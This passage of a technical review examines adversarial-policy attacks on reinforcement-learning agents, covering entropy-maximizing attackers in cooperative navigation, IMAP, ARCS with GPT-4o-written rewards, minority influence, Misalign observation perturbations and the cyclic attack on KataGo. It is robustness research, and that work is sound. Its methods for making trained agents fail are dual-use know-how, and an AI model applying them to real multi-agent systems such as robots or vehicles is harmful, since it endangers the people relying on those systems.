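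Most of the missing comparisons would be easy to run, because offline attackers can all learn from the same recorded games. There are 16 combinations of four kinds of reward (entropy, game results, random numbers and a constant reward per turn), two discount factors, and the penalty on or off. Training ten attackers for each would take 160 runs per victim. The constant reward is the most important to test, because the move maximizer in the first experiment won games against this victim just by trying to prolong them. Repeating the runs on several independently trained victims would show whether the result depends on peculiarities of one network.

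### Connect-4 and independent tests

Fujimoto and colleagues also trained a victim for Connect-4 and gave it as an example of a game whose length measures harm to the victim. They listed their network sizes for Connect-4 and Go but reported no results for either game. The near-perfect win rate of the reward-free attackers therefore comes from one game and one victim. No replication appears to have been published.

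The closest independent work is by Bairamian and colleagues, who wanted to find weaknesses in game-playing agents more quickly. Their attacker learns from game results and from a small reward for lowering its opponent's value. In Connect-4, they tested it against a search program that looked only three moves ahead and otherwise played more or less at random. Over 12 hours of training, the attacker learned much faster than one that used game results alone.

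They also tried an attacker that gave the opponent's evaluation full weight and ignored everything after the next position. In tic-tac-toe, where the opponent's evaluation was exact, this attacker did as well as the main version. In Connect-4, where the evaluation was poor, it ended with an average score of about −0.75, on a scale where −1 means losing every game. The antagonistic value agent plans further ahead, so it might have done better. Still, the result suggests that an attacker guided mainly by its victim's evaluation will do badly when that evaluation is wrong.

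Combining the two signals also helped in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. In 100 hours, attackers that used both signals reached an 85% win rate against 16 successive frozen opponents, while attackers that used only results did so against 13. These experiments suggest that a victim's value function helps an attacker. But every attacker also learned from wins and losses, so the experiments don't show whether one could have succeeded by watching moves alone.

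## What happens when such an attacker joins a cooperative team?

In Breakthrough and Havannah, the attacker is the victim's opponent. An attacker can also replace a teammate, as a hijacked warehouse robot would. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this case by replacing one member of a trained three-agent team with an attacker and recording the team's reward. The reward fell, and the drop was largest when the attacker had learned to maximize victim entropy. But a three-agent team that loses a member will do worse even if the replacement does nothing, and the researchers did not measure how much worse.

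### Cooperative navigation

The team's task is cooperative navigation, which belongs to a set of simple two-dimensional simulations called the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. Three disc-shaped agents must cover three landmarks, with one agent on each. The landmarks are not assigned in advance, so the agents have to work out which agent goes to which landmark.

The Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* is the maintained version of the task. Agents and landmarks start at random points in a square with sides of length 2. On each step, an agent can do nothing or push itself left, right, down or up, and an episode lasts 25 steps by default. Each agent observes its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The main part of the reward is

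−(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where d₁ is the distance from the first landmark to whichever agent is nearest, and likewise for the others. Each agent also loses 1 for every other agent it touches, which happens when their centers are less than 0.3 apart. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used an earlier version of the task in which the agents shared a single return, so every collision cost the whole team. The square has no walls, and agents pay no penalty for leaving it.

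### How MADDPG trains a team

Fujimoto and colleagues trained their teams with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Each agent has an actor network, which maps the agent's own observation to an action, and a critic network, which estimates the action's value from the observations and actions of all the agents. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. After training, the agents act separately, without their critics.

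A central critic takes every agent's actions as input, so its environment stays the same even as the teammates' policies change. This makes learning steadier. In cooperative navigation with three agents, MADDPG teams had 0.21 collisions per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents that learned with separate critics. Each agent's critic can also learn from a different reward, so an attacker with its own goal can train inside a team. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few people still use MADDPG itself, but many later methods have adopted its central critic.

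### Swapping in an attacker

Fujimoto and colleagues trained three teams for 2,000,000 steps each. In the first, all three agents learned from the task's reward. In the second, one member was an antagonistic value agent, which tried to lower the value function of one teammate, its victim. In the third, one member tried to maximize its victim's Shannon entropy.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran the normal team for 500 steps, then replaced one member with one of the two attackers and continued the simulation. They did this ten times with each attacker and also ran the normal team ten times without a replacement. With the antagonistic value agent, the team's reward fell and then leveled off at about −14 ± 5. With the entropy attacker, the average reward kept falling and the variance seemed to grow.

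In this test, an entropy attacker cannot raise its own reward by prolonging the game or giving the victim more legal moves, as it could in the board games. The victim always has the same five actions, and the attacker cannot make an episode longer.

However, the published pseudocode updates every agent in the team while the attacker trains, including the victim, which keeps learning from the task's reward. An adversarial policy is normally fitted to one victim, so it is surprising that these attackers did so much damage to teams they had never trained with. Perhaps teams trained in the same way share the same weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that much of the damage was unrelated to the victim.

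### What an idle teammate costs

Suppose the landmarks are at (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). With an agent on each, the team loses nothing. If the agent that should cover the third landmark stays at its starting point, (0.9, −0.4), while the others go to their own landmarks, the idle agent is 1.5 away from the third landmark and the agent at (0, 0) is 0.8 away. The team therefore loses 0.8 on every step, or 20 over an episode of 25 steps. The table compares other things the third agent might do.

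| What the third agent does | Distance penalty | Collision penalties | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers its landmark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Leaves the area | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Presses against the agent at (0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 2 | −2.8 |

The layout is not unusual. If the landmarks are placed at random and two agents cover one each, the third landmark is about 0.78 from the nearer agent on average. A team that adapted to its missing member could do slightly better. Here, one agent would cover the landmark at (0, 0.8) and the other would stay near the two that are close together, giving a loss of 0.6.

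The 2021 study compares the attacked teams only with an intact team, so its results combine the loss of a teammate with any further harm the attacker caused. Comparing the two attackers is more informative, because both left the team one member short. The entropy attacker did more damage than the antagonistic value agent, so its behavior must have mattered, but this does not show that it did the damage by making the other agents uncertain.

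### How bad is −14?

The paper's text gives no reward for the intact team, which makes −14 hard to interpret. *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-driven Communication* (2019) provides a rough scale. It lists a reward of −4.02 for a three-agent MADDPG team with an average distance of 0.34. These two numbers fit the formula

−3 × (0.34 + 1) = −4.02

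The same formula gives −3.75 for the best team in the comparison, which had an average distance of 0.25, and this matches the listed reward exactly. The formula probably fits because the code adds up three agents' rewards, each including the full distance penalty, and counts every agent as colliding with itself on every step. The Farama Foundation's current reward function leaves out these self-collisions, but a benchmarking function in the same code still counts them.

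On this scale, a perfect team gets −3 per step and a team with an idle member gets about −5.4, so −14 would be much worse than losing a teammate. But if the 2021 plots sum the shared reward over the three agents, those figures become −9 and −16.2, and the antagonistic value agent would have done less damage than an idle one. Other conventions are also possible. Lowe and colleagues give an average distance of 1.767 for the same task and training method, five times the 2019 figure.

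### Why did the reward keep falling?

An attacker can't lower the team's reward indefinitely just by leaving the starting square. As long as one agent stays there, every landmark is within 2.83 of an agent, so the total distance can't exceed 8.5. Collisions add only a few points to the penalty. If the reward kept falling, the two normal agents must eventually have left the square too.

The normal agents observe the attacker's relative position. If the attacker moved far away, they would receive values probably larger than any they had seen in training, and their networks might respond arbitrarily. Gleave and colleagues' blinding test, which replaces the attacker's position in the normal agents' observations with a constant, could check this. If the normal agents then returned to the landmarks, the attacker had been disrupting them through their observations.

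The steady decline is also odd because the average reward after the swap would stay level if the policies no longer changed and the simulation restarted every 25 steps. So either the agents were still learning or the simulation ran for hundreds of steps without a restart. In a run that long, an agent that flew off in a straight line might do as much damage as the entropy attacker.

Four simple replacements would help to separate these explanations:

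- An idle agent would show what the team loses when nobody covers the third landmark.
- An agent that moved at random would add accidental collisions.
- An agent that flew off in a straight line would show whether distance alone confuses the others.
- A normal agent from another team would show how much of the damage comes from putting strangers together. Two agents that learned different ways of dividing up the landmarks may head for the same one, although both are trying to help.

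### Whose uncertainty does the attacker maximize?

The published pseudocode raises a more basic problem. It defines the entropy attacker's reward as

−Σ μ₂(a | o₁) ln μ₂(a | o₁)

where μ₂ is the victim's policy, o₁ is the attacker's observation and the sum runs over the victim's actions. Victim entropy would use the victim's own observation, o₂. This may be a slip in the notation. But the reward for the antagonistic value agent also uses o₁, and there the pseudocode states explicitly that it is the attacker's observation.

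Taken literally, the formula measures how uncertain the victim would be if it had the attacker's position and velocity. The attacker could then raise its reward by moving to a spot where the victim's network is uncertain, without affecting the victim at all. It might even learn to help the team by covering a free landmark. An agent that has reached one has little reason to prefer one small movement to another, so the victim's network may well be uncertain there, which would earn the attacker reward.

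The literal version also requires more access. An attacker that knows the victim's action probabilities at each step still doesn't know what the victim would do in the attacker's position. To get the exact probabilities for that position, it needs a copy of the victim's network or the ability to query it, because watching the victim play isn't enough. Training one attacker with o₁ and another with o₂ would show whether the difference matters.

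### Could the attacker manage with actions alone?

The attacker has the victim's action probabilities even if the formula should use o₂. Fujimoto and colleagues did not test the version of the attacker that sees only actions in a team setting. Their counting method would need changes to work there, because positions and velocities in cooperative navigation are continuous. The attacker would almost never see the same state twice, so nearly every empirical entropy would be zero.

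An attacker could instead fit a network that predicts the victim's actions and use the entropy of its predictions. Lowe and colleagues trained such networks so that each agent could estimate its teammates' policies from their observations and actions. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to visit, teams that used the estimates did as well as teams that used the true policies, even though one of the estimated policies was quite far from the true one. An estimate can therefore be good enough for cooperation without being accurate, but an attacker that maximizes entropy needs roughly correct probabilities. The training method also gives the network a small reward for higher entropy, which could bias the attacker's entropy estimates upwards.

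### One team against another

*SUB-PLAY* tests adversarial policies between opposing teams in two other tasks from the particle environment. In the main one, the victims are predators that work together to catch faster prey, and the attacker controls the prey. The prey learn from their own reward, which falls when the predators catch them, so the attack is not reward-free. The attacker has only a partial view of the game, and in one set of tests each predator was invisible to it with a fixed probability.

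The attacker trains a separate policy for each number of predators it might see. With three predators, it trains four policies, for zero to three visible predators. Some of these situations are rare, so the policies share experience, and the attacker keeps the best version of each. The table gives results for two prey against three MADDPG predators, where each predator is invisible with probability 0.25.

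| Prey | Episodes in which the predators caught prey | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Move in a straight line until they hit something | 90% | 12.6 |
| Trained against other predators | 92% | 14.3 |
| Trained against these predators with a single policy | 78% | 7.8 |
| Trained against these predators with *SUB-PLAY* | 58% | 3.1 |

The first two rows provide the kind of comparison that the 2021 team test lacks. Prey trained against other predators did no better than prey that followed a simple rule. Only prey trained against these particular predators escaped more often.

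How they escaped is less clear. The prey learned to flee to the edge of the map at full speed, which doesn't look like a subtle exploit. They also did nearly as well when they couldn't see the predators. Predators made a catch in 64% of those episodes, compared with 63% when the prey could see everything. The blinded prey couldn't respond to what the predators did, so they must have learned during training, from their reward, which movements worked against them.

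Another test used predators that followed a simple rule instead of a trained policy. They caught the *SUB-PLAY* prey in 31% of episodes and the simple prey in 26%. This suggests that the attack exploits something specific to trained predators, though that might only be their tendency to chase. Outrunning a predator doesn't help if it moves at random, and fast prey may even run into it.

*SUB-PLAY* is, if anything, discouraging for reward-free attacks. Its attacker could succeed without seeing the victims because it learned from a reward, whereas a reward-free attacker can learn only from what it sees.

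### Later tests with faulty teammates

More recent studies of cooperative teams include some of the missing comparisons. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed the agents' actions in three ways: at random, with the action that looked worst at each step, and with a policy trained to do harm. When they disturbed a single agent, its own policy kept a weight of 80%, so the team never lost a member completely. Comparing random and trained disturbances of equal weight separates the effect of strategy from that of disruption alone.

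Their results also show that a team's robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to others. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions than teams trained with two other algorithms, but worse with disturbed observations. A team that withstood mild disturbances to all its members could still fail when a stronger disturbance affected only one.

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, use a pursuit task in the particle environment in which a teammate sometimes malfunctions. They consider both random and worst-case malfunctions, mainly to train teams that tolerate them. They point out that a single failure matters more in a small team, and cooperative navigation has only three agents. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement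 Learning*, test their teams both under attack and with members missing.

How much a team loses when a member is missing also depends on the task. *Adversarial Minority Influence* and the Misalign attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* use signals other than victim entropy against cooperative teams. In one task used to test Misalign, agents can collect food only if all of them act on it at the same time. A single idle agent would reduce that team's harvest to zero, which is the most damage any attacker could do.

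## Which other signals can stand in for the victim's reward?

Since 2021, researchers have trained attackers on several alternatives to victim entropy: a simple success signal with bonuses for exploring, estimates of how badly the victims are doing, reward functions written by a language model, influence over teammates, and disagreement between teammates' observations. Attackers using the first four still receive information during training about whether the attack is succeeding. Only the attacker that uses disagreement between observations trains without that information, but it alters the victims' inputs.

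### A success signal with bonuses for exploring

Zheng and colleagues call their method IMAP, for intrinsically motivated adversarial policy. The attacker sees the full state of the environment and learns whether the victim succeeded. If the attacker almost never succeeds, this signal teaches it very little, so IMAP adds a bonus for exploring. The attacker maximizes

−(victim's success rate) + τ × bonus

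where the weight τ starts at 1. Zheng and colleagues tried four bonuses:

- **State coverage** is the entropy of the states that come up when the current attacker plays. It is high when the attacker's games pass evenly through many states.
- **Policy coverage** is the same quantity for all the attacker's games so far, so the attacker gains by reaching states that its earlier versions neglected.
- **Risk** rewards the attacker for keeping the victim close to a chosen state, by default the one where the victim started.
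- **Divergence** rewards the attacker for acting differently from its earlier versions.

The robots' states are continuous, so IMAP measures how far a state is from its nearest neighbors among the recorded states instead of counting visits. A large distance means the state is rare.

A bonus can distract the attacker from its goal, so IMAP can adjust the bonus's weight, τ, during training. It sets τ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ starts at zero and changes after each update by −η times the change in the attacker's success rate. With η = 5, a first fall of 10 percentage points raises λ from 0 to 0.5 and lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. Under this formula, the weight falls only when the success rate falls, although Zheng and colleagues describe the attacker as shifting from exploring to exploiting as training goes on.

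They tested the policy-coverage bonus, with this adjustment, in two of the robot games that Gleave and colleagues had used. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 83.91% of games, compared with 59.64% for an attacker that learned from results alone. In Kick and Defend, the figures were 56.96% and 47.02%. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker without the bonus collapsed on the ground, while the attacker with it learned to intercept the runner and make it fall. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better blocking rather than from exploiting a flaw in how the runner reacts to what it sees. Gleave and colleagues' blinding test could distinguish between these explanations.

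In these games, the bonus has one part for the attacker's states and one for the victim's. When Zheng and colleagues removed the victim's part, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell back to about 60%. The attacker's gain therefore came almost entirely from driving the victim into unfamiliar states rather than from varying its own position.

The four bonuses differ much more in tasks with a single robot, where the attacker adds small disturbances to the robot's observations. The table gives the victim's average score in tasks where it earns reward only for reaching a goal, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

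| Task | No attack | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

A bonus that helps an attacker explore doesn't reliably lead it to harm the victim. The risk bonus made the attack on Walker succeed almost completely but left HalfCheetah unharmed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this bonus suits robots that fall over easily. In HalfCheetah, the attacker would have done better with the success signal alone.

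IMAP also reduced the scores of robots trained to resist attacks on their inputs. The strongest defense tested, WocaR, estimates the worst return an agent could get under small disturbances and trains the agent to raise that return. Robots trained with WocaR still lost 34% to 54% of their scores in the three tasks that included them, but attacks without any bonus caused most of that loss.

| Robot trained with WocaR | Score without attack | Attack without a bonus | Best IMAP attack |
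|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 (49% loss) | 1,646 (54% loss) |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,871 (31% loss) | 2,740 (34% loss) |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 (29% loss) | 3,734 (38% loss) |

The last column shows the best of four attacks, chosen after the results were known, and a different bonus worked best for each robot. Walker scores varied by more than 1,100 points from episode to episode, so the 131-point difference over 300 episodes could be due to chance.

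### Estimating how badly the victims are doing

Peng and colleagues study attackers that are bystanders, neither opponents nor teammates of the victims. A neutral car on a highway, for example, can get in the victims' way. The attackers see only their own surroundings during an episode and learn how the victims' task turned out at the end.

The basic design is a weighted sum of signs of failure:

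attacker's reward = w₁ × damage to the victims + w₂ × delay to their task

Someone has to set the weights by hand for each task. Calculating damage and delay at every step also requires a view of the whole environment, which a bystander lacks. Peng and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network to estimate a reward from what the attackers can see. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(final score − sum of the estimated rewards)²

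The final score is zero if the victims complete their task and large if they fail, with no separate measure of damage or delay along the way. The network spreads this score over the episode. An attacker trained on the network's estimates is therefore learning from the victims' success or failure, much like the attackers trained by Gleave and colleagues.

A single episode does not determine how to divide its score among the steps. If a four-step episode ends with a score of 1, estimates of 0, 0, 0 and 1 fit as well as four estimates of 0.25. The network can learn which moments matter only by comparing many episodes, for example by finding that the victims usually fail after an attacker has blocked a certain lane.

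The attack worked in four StarCraft II battles and two driving simulations:

| Task | Victims' success rate without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One Marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight Marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

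Both driving tests used three attacking cars. These could cause trouble at an intersection even if they drove at random, so a comparison with no attack exaggerates what the attackers learned. For a better comparison, Peng and colleagues also trained attackers in the same tasks with a traditional reward, the negative of the victims' own. These attackers lowered the victims' success rate by an average of 25% on the highway and 30% at the intersection, compared with 90% and 45% for attackers trained on the estimates. The mere presence of other cars therefore probably explains only a small part of the damage, at least on the highway.

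The estimates also helped in two of three StarCraft battles. With eight Marines on each side, they produced an average reduction of 80%, compared with 20% for the traditional reward. With mixed teams, the reductions were 80% and 15%. In the hardest battle, both kinds of attacker achieved a 90% reduction. When a task is already difficult for the victims, an attacker sees plenty of failures and needs less help learning from them.

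Peng and colleagues also tried calculating the step-by-step reward for damage and delay with a view of the whole environment. The estimates, made with a more limited view, did better in the easier tasks and about as well in the others. Retraining the victims against fixed attackers raised their success rate under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered their success rate when not attacked from 95% to 35%.

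### Rewards written by a language model

Instead of choosing a substitute objective by hand, a researcher can ask a language model to write one. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method called ARCS, in which GPT-4o writes the attacker's reward function as computer code. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the environment, the attacker's observations and the conditions for winning, and writes four candidate reward functions.
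2. An attacker trains briefly with each candidate.
3. GPT-4o compares the win rates and other training statistics and picks the best candidate.
4. The best function and its statistics go into the prompt for the next round.

After four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o, the attacker trains at length on the winning reward function. In humanoid sumo, this function rewards the attacker for standing upright, staying near its opponent and making the opponent tilt, among other things. As the attacker's win rate rises from zero to 50%, the weight on fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and the weight on standing falls.

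ARCS then trains a separate policy to select 20 to 40 critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one would lower the victim's return the most. In these states, the attacker earns extra reward for changing the victim's actions a lot while changing its observations only a little.

The table gives attack success rates in three robot games and three driving tasks. The first comparison attacker learned from wins and losses. The second used Guo and colleagues' method, which takes both players' rewards into account.

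| Environment | Wins and losses | Both players' rewards | Written reward | Written reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sumo | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from an on-ramp | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

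The written rewards added 6 to 18 percentage points to the better of the two older methods, with the largest gains in driving. Training on critical states added another 3 to 7 points. It also improved the two older methods by 4 to 8 points, so its benefit does not depend on the written reward.

ARCS is a black-box attack in that the attacker never reads the victim's network weights, but it still relies on reward information. The final reward functions for all three robot games include a bonus for winning and a term for the opponent's reward. In sumo, the attacker loses a tenth of the reward its opponent earns. The prompt also allows the reward function to query the victim's policy for its action in a slightly altered state, although none of the three final functions does this. Finding critical states requires even more access, because it involves replacing the victim's actions and measuring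 its return.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the gains to rewards tailored to each victim's weaknesses. But most terms in the sumo reward function would help a robot fight any opponent, and may simply have made it easier to learn to stand and push. Training attackers against one victim with a reward function developed for another would show how much the tailoring matters.

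The test of the critical states also shows a limitation of victim entropy. Making the victim act at random in arbitrarily chosen states raised its failure rate by only 3 to 6 points across the six environments, compared with 23 to 35 points when it acted at random in the same number of critical states. Random choices therefore do most of their harm in a small share of states, and victim entropy does not single out those states.

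### Influence over teammates

Adversarial minority influence, the method of Li and colleagues, comes closest to the 2021 attack because one of its ingredients is an entropy of the victims' actions. The attacker is a member of a cooperative team and tries to change what its teammates do. A natural measure of influence is the mutual information between the attacker's action A and a victim's next action V:

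I(A; V) = H(V) − H(V | A)

H(V) is the entropy of the victim's next action when the attacker's action is unknown, and H(V | A) is the entropy that remains once it is known. Both take the current state and the other agents' actions as given. The difference measures how much knowing the attacker's action helps predict the victim's.

Suppose the attacker has two possible actions and the victim can go left or right. The table gives the entropies, in nats, for three cases.

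| Attacker | Victim | H(V) | H(V given A) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Goes left after one action and right after the other | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | Chooses at random, whatever the attacker does | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues keep H(V) and drop H(V | A). They argue that a frozen victim is much harder to change than the attacker's own policy, so the attacker would most easily lower H(V | A) by choosing actions that fit what its teammates would have done anyway. This would make the teammates predictable without harming them. The paper's experiments support this argument. Attackers rewarded for mutual information often did worse than attackers with no influence reward, and giving mutual information more weight made the results worse.

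Without the second term, H(V | A), the attacker can't distinguish its influence from randomness that was already there. H(V) is the same in the first two rows of the table, although the attacker controls the victim completely in the first and has no effect on it in the second.

H(V) resembles victim entropy, since maximizing it pushes the victim's action probabilities towards a uniform distribution, but it also averages over the actions the attacker might have taken. In the first row, the victim's action is fully predictable once the attacker has moved, so victim entropy is zero, while H(V) is 0.69. An attacker maximizing H(V) would therefore get a learning signal from a greedy victim, against which the 2021 reward is zero everywhere. It could also raise H(V) just by acting more randomly.

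The attacker doesn't need the victims' action probabilities. Instead, a network learns to predict the victims' next actions from the state and every agent's current action. This avoids relying on counts, which were sparse in the 2021 method.

Li and colleagues did not stop at entropy, because pushing victims away from their usual actions need not make a team fail. They replaced the uniform distribution with a target action for each victim. A second learning agent, which sees the whole state, chooses the targets and learns from the attacker's reward which ones lead to failure. The attacker then maximizes

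its own task reward + λ × how closely the victims' predicted actions match the targets

It needs the state and the task reward only during training. Afterwards it acts on its own observations.

Li and colleagues tested the method on physical robots and, in simulation, on six StarCraft II battles and six tasks in which several agents control different joints of one robot. It did more damage than four other attacks in 10 of the 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft II battle of 10 Marines against 11, the attacker's teammates split into two groups, reached the enemy at different times, and fired at different targets instead of killing one enemy at a time.

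Peng and colleagues object that these results don't separate the attacker's influence from the loss of a teammate. In their own experiments, just making one teammate act at random severely raised the failure rate. The objection applies to the total damage, but less to the comparison between attacks, since every attack took over a teammate.

In the most relevant experiment for victim entropy, Li and colleagues replaced the targets with the entropy term in one StarCraft battle and one robot task. The attack became weaker in both, so choosing a harmful direction helped more than spreading the victims' actions evenly. Because the attacker still received its task reward, the experiment shows only that entropy is a worse addition to that reward than a target is. It did not test whether an attacker could succeed with entropy alone.

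### Disagreement between teammates' observations

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a signal that involves neither rewards nor actions. Its Misalign attacker reads what each member of a team observes, then alters those observations so that the members' views of the environment no longer agree. It works in two stages:

1. The attacker records the team's observations and trains an alignment network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others.
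2. During the attack, it searches at every step for small changes to the observations that make the network's predictions as wrong as possible. No number in an observation may change by more than a set budget ε.

Suppose two agents both see an object at position 0.5, and the network has learned to predict that each agent's reading equals the other's. The attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. Moving both readings to 0.6 leaves the prediction error at zero, while moving one to 0.6 and the other to 0.4 creates an error of 0.2 in each prediction. The attacker therefore prefers the second change, which sends the agents to different places.

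Like victim entropy, disagreement between agents is only a stand-in for harm, but its link to harm is easier to defend in a cooperative task. Several agents that must act on the same piece of food will fail if they disagree about where it is. In the tests, returns fell fastest in foraging tasks of this kind.

The researchers used 22 tasks: ten in foraging, six in a simulated warehouse and six in StarCraft. They also tested the Hadamard attack, which adds a fixed pattern of disturbances. One of their comparison attackers trained a copy of the victims from recorded observations and actions and used that copy to find harmful disturbances.

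| Tasks | Results against the imitation-based attack |
|---|---|
| Foraging | Misalign or Hadamard did as well or better in 6 of 10 tasks |
| Warehouse | The two attacks came close in 5 of 6 tasks |
| StarCraft | Misalign did better at many budgets in 5 of 6 tasks |

In two of the StarCraft tasks, Misalign did almost as well as an attacker with full access to the victims' networks. It needed little data. The main tests used observations from 5,000 steps, but 1,000 were often enough, and using up to 100,000 did not consistently help. The imitation-based attacker also had 5,000 steps, but copying a policy may take more data than learning how observations are related, so the comparison might favor imitation if both attackers had longer records.

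Misalign does worse when agents see only their immediate surroundings, because their observations then have little in common. In foraging tasks with limited views, the Hadamard attack did as well as Misalign or better without reading any data. The alignment network still helped choose which agents to attack in these tasks when the attacker could disturb only some of them.

The attack can also slow a team without stopping it. In one foraging task, episodes became almost four times as long at the largest budget. In other tasks, however, they became slightly shorter at some smaller budgets.

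All of these results depend on the attacker being able to change the agents' observations. An attacker that could act only as a player in the game would have to create disagreement by moving, perhaps by showing itself to one teammate while hiding from another. It would have far fewer options, so Misalign's results are weak evidence of how well it would do.

### What does less information cost?

An attack called "black-box" may still use the victims' reward. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker that sees only the victims' observations and actions. It imitates the victims, picks one agent at each step and alters that agent's observation to make it take a harmful action. But the policy that picks the agent and the action learns from the negative of the team's reward. The attack reduced the victims' win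 rate from 100% to zero in two StarCraft battles. In cooperative navigation, which the 2021 team attack also used, it lowered the team's reward from −547 to −1,059. A comparison attack that disturbed every agent's observations at random did almost the same damage, lowering the reward to −1,057.

The next table compares what the attackers learn about the outcome during training and how they act on their victims.

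| Method | Outcome information during training | How the attacker acts |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP | Whether the victim succeeded | Plays the game or alters inputs |
| Estimated failure | Whether the victims succeeded | Plays as a bystander |
| ARCS | Game result and the opponent's reward | Plays the game |
| Adversarial minority influence | A task reward for the attacker | Plays as a teammate |
| Misalign | None | Alters inputs |
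| Chen and colleagues' attack | The team's reward | Alters inputs |

Success rates from different studies can't show how useful each piece of information is, because the same method gives very different results from one study to another. In You Shall Not Pass, attackers that learned from wins and losses won 86% of games in Gleave and colleagues' best training run, about 60% in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 51% in the ARCS tests. The best attackers in the two later studies won 84% and 85%, about the same as Gleave and colleagues' best run. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 76% success rate for an attack that reads the victim's value function, but this doesn't show that reading the value function is a disadvantage.

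Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Comparisons with Misalign suggest that an attacker who can alter inputs does almost as well without seeing the victims' actions, at least when the attacker has only a short record of their behavior. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a bystander who knows the final outcome loses little by seeing only part of the environment.

None of these studies removes the outcome from an attacker that has to play the game, so they can't show how much that would weaken the attack. Small changes to two of the methods would test this. IMAP's attacker could train on the policy-coverage bonus alone, and the attacker in adversarial minority influence could train on the entropy term without its task reward. The second test would resemble the 2021 attack on a cooperative team, but would use predicted actions instead of the victim's true action probabilities.

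## Do stronger or defended victims hold up?

The board-game victims of 2021 had trained only against random players, so their defeats provide little evidence about strong agents. The best evidence about strong agents comes from Go, where attackers have beaten programs that play far better than any human. These attackers learned from wins and losses, and they could query the victim's neural network as often as they liked. Their success shows that very strong victims can have serious weaknesses, but not that an attacker could find them without the reward.

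### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo then checks these guesses by searching possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the search. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

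The attacker had a similar network and search, but it played its training games against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself. Whenever its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the reply from KataGo's network. It began with random weights, so at first it would have lost nearly every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The 2021 attackers that learned from game results trained without this progression and had very few wins to learn from.

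The first successful attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new attacker.

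In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
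| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, while the attacker used only 600 visits per move. Training the attacker did take a lot of computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

Amateurs can beat this attacker, which is strong evidence that it exploits a particular flaw in KataGo. A program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple fixed strategies, a comparison missing from the 2021 board-game experiments. None worked well against KataGo with the passing rule, although one won almost half its games as white against KataGo without it.

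### Confident until the last moment

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of each game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

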